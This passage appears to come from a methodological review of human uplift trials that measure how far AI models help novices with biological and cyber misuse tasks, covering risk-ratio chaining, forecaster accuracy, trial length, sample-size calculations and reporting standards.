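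Raising both ends of the interval to the fifth power assumes that the unknown ratio is the same at every step. If the five ratios instead varied independently, high and low ones would partly cancel, and the interval would shrink to roughly 1.4 to 24. That interval excludes 1, so assuming independence could make an inconclusive trial look like proof of a benefit. The correct interval is probably somewhere between the two.

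Hong and colleagues had used a more careful chain to plan the trial. They took success rates from pilot simulations and allowed for a moderate correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production.

| Task | Assumed: control | Assumed: model | Actual: control | Actual: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
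| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Without the correlation, the chain would have given 13% and 31%, which are closer to the outcome but still far off. The inputs were the main problem. The planners were about right on cell culture but much too optimistic about the other two tasks, even though they had run pilots in the same laboratory project. Someone chaining the steps of a real attack would have to guess at steps that nobody has piloted.

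For all these reasons, a modest effect per task doesn't limit the effect on a project. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to a typical task of the kind the trial included. A project might contain one step with a ratio of 50, which novices almost never manage alone but often manage with a model. It might also contain a step that 99% of people fail and the model doesn't help with. The project would then succeed at most 1% of the time, however much the model helped with the other steps.

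Researchers can check the multiplication by asking experts about the whole chain as well as its links. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had graders estimate the chance of success for each element of an attack plan and, separately, for the entire plan. Some plans written with the model's help received ratings equal to expert instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, so good instructions for individual elements evidently didn't guarantee a measurably better plan.

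One comparison in the same study was meant to measure how much a model improves an existing plan. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. No group got a second day without the model, so the measured improvement includes any gain that another day of work would have brought anyway.

#### From steps to attacks

Some researchers go on to estimate how a person's abilities translate into real attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the rest, the researchers used language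 models in place of experts. The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from the estimates to get a range of total risk.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. This matters for long projects because people use some of the extra time to make more attempts, which a trial with a deadline doesn't count. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

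For biology, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a six-part chain that runs from the number of people with some relevant training to the deaths in an epidemic. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%) if AI enabled a further 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, 0.1% and 0.6%, but they were reviewing his report, so their agreement isn't independent.

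The 10% figure depends on an unstated time limit. How many graduates could make a virus depends on whether they have two months or two years to try, so a trial's deadline affects every later step of the calculation, including the final estimate of deaths.

### Replaying recorded decisions

Researchers can also estimate how a newer model would have changed the results of an old trial. They give the model the participants' original prompts, score its advice and estimate how many more participants would have succeeded. This requires transcripts, notebooks and a decision with a clearly right answer.

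Rodriguez and colleagues did most of this for the choice of DNA pieces and method in the cloning task. The last step, from better advice to more successes, needs something like this:

extra successes = people who chose wrongly × share of new advice that is right × share who would follow it × success rate afterwards

If 90% of the new advice is right and half of the 31 people who chose wrongly follow it, about 14 of them would choose correctly. At the upper estimate of 41% for success after a correct choice, about six more people would succeed, which would raise the risk ratio on cloning from 0.85 to about 1.25. Nobody has measured the share who would follow the advice, and the result depends heavily on it.

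A replay also becomes less realistic after the first message. A participant who got a better answer would have asked a different next question, so the rest of the transcript no longer applies. Researchers could have another model play the participant, but the results would then depend on how well that model imitates a confused novice.

The method is cheap, can be repeated for every new model, and is the only one of the five that uses real novices' questions to estimate the effect of a better model. It doesn't show what novices would do with more time, and it leaves out their hands-on work. It could still provide indirect evidence about time, because a novice who is told the right answer in week three doesn't spend weeks four to eight pursuing a wrong answer.

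### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can in principle take everything into account, including things that no trial measures. The laboratory trial gave a rare chance to check their forecasts. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Without models | With models |
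|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The people who knew most about laboratory work made the least accurate forecasts, but the groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

Forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices with models would succeed. Their overall forecast of 27% would mean about 21 successes in the model arm, but there were four, far too few for chance to explain. Their 12% forecast for the control arm would mean about nine successes, and chance could easily have reduced that to the five observed. The trial is too small to show that forecasters also overestimated the relative effect of the models, because the ratio between the two forecasts, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24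 to 2.62.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered a second survey after learning the results. Their median forecast for the model arm's success rate was now 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% for a repeat in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters may have agreed this closely more because they had all seen the same result and one another's forecasts than because they knew the likely rate. Even if the true rate were 7%, a trial of the same size could easily produce anywhere from one success to ten. The forecasters also answered before Rodriguez and colleagues published evidence that bad advice had caused many of the failures, which is a reason to expect a higher success rate than they forecast.

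The forecasts are less well supported for longer use. Most respondents thought that success in the eight-week tasks would correlate strongly with novices' ability to complete a full virus project over several months. This is plausible, but nobody has run the longer project to test it. People who were wrong by a factor of five about a well-described trial with a fixed deadline could easily be wrong by more about an open-ended one, in either direction.

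Forecasters treated the trial as only a partial guide to real attacks. If a repeat found that 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, a fivefold difference, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, found a larger shift. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That question was about test scores, and the laboratory trial later showed that strong scores needn't bring novices much success.

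### Setting an upper bound

Researchers can try to set an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, rather than predict what one would. They give the task to people more skilled than the attacker, along with a helpful-only model and generous support, and see whether anyone succeeds. If nobody does, weaker attackers presumably wouldn't either.

In Anthropic's virus protocol trial, none of the 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote a protocol free of critical failures. But if the true success rate were 22%, a group of 12 would still have no successes about one time in twenty, so the trial can't rule out that rate. To lower this upper limit to 1%, Anthropic would have needed about 300 biologists, none of whom succeeded.

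For a trial to set an upper bound, its conditions must also be stronger than an attacker's in every way that matters. The biologists had more training than most attackers but only 16 hours, while a less skilled attacker might have six months and a chance to learn from failed attempts. The trial therefore sets a rough upper bound only for people with the same 16 hours. Researchers could partly fix this by letting participants continue until they had no further ideas, but that would still not account for an attacker who takes a course and tries again.

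Weaker studies can't provide a bound at all. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that its comparison of two models was not statistically significant, then says "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices. That doesn't follow, because a small trial that finds no clear difference between two models can't show that either adds nothing beyond what a search engine provides. The low scores suggest only that novices rarely wrote good plans with either model. Hong and colleagues are more careful, and warn against using their own much larger trial to estimate worst-case risk.

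### Do short trials understate the danger or overstate it?

People who think short trials understate the danger point out that an attacker can repeat a failed step for months, learn to use the model better, and switch to better models and tools released after the trial ended. In their view, the laboratory trial recorded what hourly-paid students did with models that are now out of date. Jia and colleagues' argument against relying on inexperience supports the same conclusion.

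People who think the trials overstate the danger point to the burdens that the organisers removed, such as obtaining materials, keeping the work secret and making the separate steps work together. Hong and colleagues say their results don't show that participants could complete a whole project without further expertise or resources. Past predictions have also been exaggerated. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, lists as one of the field's "myths" the idea that amateur biology would offer bioterrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they need. It traces the idea partly to a 2003 article that described the home molecular laboratory as "not far off". The paper predates chatbots, so it can't show how much they help, but it is a reminder that cheaper tools don't automatically produce capable amateurs.

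The two sides are often discussing different quantities. Leaving out the need to obtain materials and avoid detection overstates how often attackers would succeed, but the effect on uplift can vary. Suppose the success rate in a trial is 5% without a model and 10% with one, and only one attacker in ten would get through the omitted stages.

| Model's effect on the omitted stages | Without the model | With the model | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
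|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1% | 2 | 0.5 points |
| Doubles success there too | 0.5% | 2% | 4 | 1.5 points |

In both rows, the trial greatly overstates how many people would succeed and how many successes the model would add. In the second row, it also understates the risk ratio by half. Even if the sceptics are right about materials and secrecy, the model's relative effect could still be larger than the trial found.

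Which side is right probably depends on the kind of work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. For hacking and other digital tasks, short trials mostly omit longer working time, better tools and active defenders, and newer models with better tools have already weakened one reassuring result. For biology, the omitted stages are mostly physical and harder for a model to do for someone, so the reassuring trials deserve somewhat more trust, though mainly as evidence about the models they tested.

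### Trained people and novices

Another objection is that most of these trials study the wrong people. Someone with training can ask better questions, notice when a model is wrong and use its advice in the lab. Trained people may therefore gain dangerous abilities well before novices do, in which case a trial of novices would detect the danger too late. Past attackers also resemble trained people more than complete beginners. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which pursued biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher. Models may be particularly useful to experts in neighbouring fields, who lack only some of the necessary knowledge.

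The main counterargument is that there are far more novices than experts. The table compares the groups using Righetti's central estimates for lone attackers. Its last two columns multiply his rounded figures for the size of each group, the share able to make a virus and the share of those who would try in a given year, without accounting for arrests.

| Group | People | Able to make a virus: now | Able: with AI | Capable attackers per year: now | Per year: with AI |
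|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.002 | 0.04 |

On these figures, the PhDs account for about half of the danger now. With the assumed AI, they would account for about a tenth, even though the share of them able to make a virus rises by more percentage points than in any other group. So the argument for studying experts is strongest while models help novices only a little, which is roughly what the laboratory trial found for mid-2025. If models help ordinary graduates as much as Righetti assumes, those graduates would account for most of the danger because there are more of them. The figures are guesses about very rare events, and they cover only lone attackers making known viruses. Organised groups with several trained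 members could change each group's share of the danger.

No published laboratory trial has measured how much models help trained biologists. In his essay for METR, Righetti says trials of expert teams working on new designs will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define. He wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

### Inferences that survive

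Whichever side is right, a short trial gives a minimum for how many people would succeed in a longer one under the same conditions, because the number who have succeeded can't fall over time. With the same laboratory and support, at least as many people in the control arm would have learned all three core skills in six months as did in eight weeks. A short trial gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for uplift, because the control arm could catch up or fall further behind with more time.

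Successes in a trial are also better evidence about longer or freer use than failures are. RAND's follow-up showed that a coding agent could complete the hacking challenges in under an hour, so no later result could show that a patient novice with that agent lacks the means to complete them. But novices who fail within a limit of eight hours or eight weeks might have succeeded with one more day.

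Four of the 77 people in the laboratory trial succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13%. Mid-2025 models therefore did not enable most novices like these to complete the core tasks within eight weeks, even with the laboratory and materials supplied. The same people might have found the tasks easier with six months or the models of late 2026, but not with less support.

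## Choosing and reporting the limits of a trial

A longer trial matches an attacker's schedule more closely, but the models it tests are older by the time the results appear. Participants in the Active Site laboratory trial finished work on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results 180 days later, on 18 February 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues later reanalysed the chat transcripts and found a mistake the models had made, but newer models no longer made it by the time the reanalysis appeared in November 2026.

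Suppose the trial had still started on 26 June 2025 and taken as long to analyse, but had run for two days or six months.

| Length of trial | Last day | Results published | First session to results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 27 June 2025 | 24 December 2025 | 26 weeks |
| 8 weeks (actual) | 22 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | 34 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 25 December 2025 | 23 June 2026 | 52 weeks |

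The six-month version would have appeared in the month that Anthropic released Mythos 5. A two-day version would have saved only eight weeks, because most of the delay came after the last session. A real two-day trial might save more, since written plans are probably quicker to analyse than laboratory work. Researchers who want current results may therefore gain more from faster analysis than from a shorter trial. If Hong and colleagues had halved the 180 days between the last session and publication, they could have run the trial for nearly 13 more weeks and still published on the same date.

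Even eight weeks is too long to fit before most releases. In his essay for METR, Righetti says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. He would run long trials on a separate schedule and use them to check whether the quick automated tests developers run on every model predict what people can do. This works only if a company can reverse its decision. If a later trial finds uplift, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall a model people have already downloaded.

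The right length also depends on the question the trial is meant to answer. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate two questions: how well users can do a task with AI now, and how well they would do it with the same model after a few years of getting better at using AI. A short trial with quick publication suits the first question. Safety decisions often depend on the second, which no affordable trial answers directly.

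### The cost in participants

The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on how common success is. For two arms of equal size, the usual approximation is:

people per arm = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the control and model arms. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, a is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power), b is 0.84.

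Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that about 75 people per arm would give 90% power, and they recruited 76 and 77. But only 6.6% of the control arm succeeded. If models doubled this rate to 13.2%, the gap would be 6.6 percentage points instead of the planned 21.6, and detecting it would take about 318 people per arm. At its actual size, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

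| Success rates, control and model | People per arm, 5% level | People per arm, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% | 67 | 113 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 318 | 539 |
| 20% and 40% | 79 | 134 |

The last column uses the stricter level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about the effects of AI. A stricter level reduces false alarms, which matter when a result could influence regulation. But with a fixed number of participants, it also makes missed effects more common, and in a misuse trial, missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm. The guidelines also recommend reporting the effect size with its interval, which is more useful than a pass or fail result at either level.

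A trial of 636 people would be nearly six times the median size of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, which was 110 participants. Active Site's laboratory already ran a morning and an afternoon session each day, so it would need five rounds, or 40 weeks, to test 636 people in groups the size of the original. Unless several laboratories ran the trial at once, its results could be as out of date as those of a trial that gave participants enough time.

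A longer trial might need fewer people. If more time raised the control arm's success rate to 20% and model access still doubled it to 40%, 79 people per arm would be enough. But the risk ratio may fall as more people succeed, so researchers can't count on being able to run a smaller trial.

Researchers also have to guess the success rate in advance. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate; if two of ten people succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

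In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos researchers argue that people and conditions vary too much for formal hypothesis testing, and that uplift studies should instead aim for a detailed record of what participants did. The records from the Active Site trial did let Rodriguez and colleagues find the bad cloning advice. But a detailed record of ten people can't show how often the model made the difference, so researchers also need formal hypothesis testing.

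#### Two durations or two allowances

The guidelines say that testing whether uplift differs between eight weeks and six months takes about four times as many people as measuring a single effect. Splitting the participants between two durations halves the number of people behind each effect, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one effect from the other doubles the variance again. This would raise a sample of 636 people to about 2,500 if the difference between the two effects is as large as the original effect, and to about 10,000 if it is half as large.

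Comparing two allowances is a little simpler because only the model arm has one. But a larger allowance probably adds less than having the model at all. If it raised success from 13.2% to 16.5%, half the gain from the model itself, researchers would need about 1,820 people with each allowance. Testing both durations and both allowances together would take a control group and two model groups for each duration, or six groups in total.

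### Designs that make results easier to extend

Studying duration takes far fewer participants if researchers score the same people at several times instead of recruiting separate groups for each deadline. Suppose that 6.6% of the control arm and 13.2% of the model arm have succeeded at eight weeks, and 20% and 33.2% have succeeded by a later deadline, so the gap has doubled from 6.6 to 13.2 percentage points. Detecting that change would take about 4,000 people with separate groups, but only about 1,000 if researchers scored everyone twice. Early successes count at both times, so they cancel out when one gap is subtracted from the other, leaving only the people who succeed between the two deadlines.

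An early score from a long trial isn't quite the result of a short one, because people pace themselves. Someone with six months to finish may have done less by week eight than someone whose trial ends that week. Scoring participants during the trial can also give them feedback they wouldn't otherwise have had. Researchers need to name the main scoring time in advance, because testing accumulating results five times at the 5% level gives about a 14% chance of a false positive.

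Researchers can also split the task into segments and let participants attempt each one even if they failed the one before, as the Los Alamos researchers recommend. A short trial then produces some evidence about the late steps. But splitting the task hides how errors carry over from one step to the next, and those errors could be what stops a real project.

#### Continuing past the deadline

If a longer trial for everyone costs too much, researchers can continue with a random sample of the people who haven't yet succeeded. The sample stands in for the rest:

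success by week 16 = success by week 8 + (share not successful by week 8) × (share of the sample who then succeed)

If 6.6% have succeeded by week eight and 10% of those sampled from the rest succeed by week 16, the estimated success rate at week 16 is 6.6% + 93.4% × 10%, or about 16%. The researchers should sample both arms and leave the control arm without AI until the second deadline.

A small sample would provide little information about the difference between the arms, but it could still help show whether a success curve has levelled off. If none of 40 people in the control arm succeeded in eight more weeks, the true success rate for that period would probably be below about 7%.

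The sample has to be random because volunteers would probably be unusually keen. The people in it also have to stay available, which can be difficult. Most of Active Site's participants were undergraduates and the trial ended in late August, so many might have had to leave for classes.

#### Randomising access and training

Researchers can test whether more use of a model causes more success by randomising how much each participant may use it. This requires extra participants, so it is more realistic for written or hacking tasks than for laboratory work.

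Training participants before the trial can replace some of the practice an attacker would get over several months. Most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought participants should have training or experience with AI if a trial is meant to find the most a model can do. But the result then applies to practised users and may overstate what a beginner could do in the first week. Training can also leak knowledge about the task. Giving it to both arms avoids an unfair advantage. Hong and colleagues did this with four hours of training that used general and biology-related examples but none from the study. Four hours is still far less than six months of regular use, and AI training can't replace laboratory practice.

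#### Rerunning fixed decisions

Researchers can keep a trial's results current for longer by replaying its decisions with newer models, and they could do this much faster if they planned for it. Before the trial starts, they could choose several decisions with clear right answers. During the trial, they could save the questions participants ask about those decisions and record what each person then does. When a new model comes out, they could score its answers within a day. Rodriguez and colleagues had to work from records the trial had collected for other purposes, and their results came out 15 months after the trial ended.

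The scores still wouldn't show whether people would follow the new advice. A developer might also train a model on the saved questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score would then overstate how much it helps with new ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful uplift, proposes using predictive models to extend results to newer AI systems. Researchers would still have to run an occasional new trial to check the predictions.

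### What the published guidance recommends

The guidance is recent and not binding. McCaslin and colleagues published the STREAM reporting standard in August 2025. Its 28 criteria cover automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift trials. STREAM warns that AI's effect on learning a skill may be very different over days than over weeks or months. It acknowledges that long trials may not be feasible before a release, but tells evaluators to flag the limitation. It also recommends reporting which models participants could use, whether safeguards were on, and any extra tools or training in using AI that participants received. It notes that people with several models can use one to check another, which may improve their results but makes it hard to assess a single model.

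Some of the criteria for automated tests would suit uplift trials too. Developers should name the exact model version they tested and explain how it differs from the released one. They should also predict how performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for a model that people can download. In an uplift trial, developers would then at least have to state what they expect to happen after the deadline.

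*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, contains 33 recommendations. It lists short duration, insufficient follow-up and changes in the model during a study as separate threats to a result. Short trials can also overstate uplift, for example if people work harder at first because the tool is new. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, and they give a standard form for stating a result that includes the population, task, type of access, comparison and study period. For the laboratory trial, this would be roughly:

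*Among novices attempting three core laboratory tasks, access to mid-2025 models changed the completion rate by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval about −9 to 6), compared with the internet without AI, over eight weeks.*

The guidelines are a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them are better.

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues illustrate why such rules are necessary. One practitioner said that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. Another noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests although its name hadn't changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between the arms can still be valid, but it measures a changing product. If some participants get the update before others, even that comparison may be unreliable. Paskov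 and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee researchers a fixed, clearly labelled version for the length of a study. Only one of the 16 practitioners worked for an AI company, so the interviews can't show how willing companies would be to do this.

None of these documents sets a minimum length for a trial. That is reasonable, since a suitable length for a hacking task would be far too short for growing cells, but it means researchers must justify their own choice. They should state what kind of attacker they have in mind, estimate how long that person would work, and say how far the trial falls short of that time.

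### The minimum a report should state

Readers need the following facts to judge how far a result might extend. The second column gives the main details for the laboratory trial.

| What to state | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|
| Who took part | 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience |
| Contact hours and calendar window | 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Work allowed between sessions | None |
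| Model versions and any changes | Mid-2025 models from three companies; GPT-5 added on 7 August and Opus 4.1 on 18 August |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off |
| Usage allowance and actual use | No stated cap on prompts; an average of 23 a day |
| AI training | Four hours for both arms |
| Control arm's tools | Internet with AI tools blocked |
| When researchers measured success | At the deadline, with dates for earlier successes |
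| People who left early or missed too many sessions | 25 |
| Power | About 36% for a doubling of the odds |

Reports should also state how many people in each arm were still trying at the deadline and how many had given up. Some details of a misuse trial are too sensitive to publish, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show these to an independent body and publish a statement from it. But publishing a trial's hours, model versions and usage limits would hardly help an attacker, so secrecy is a poor reason to leave them out.
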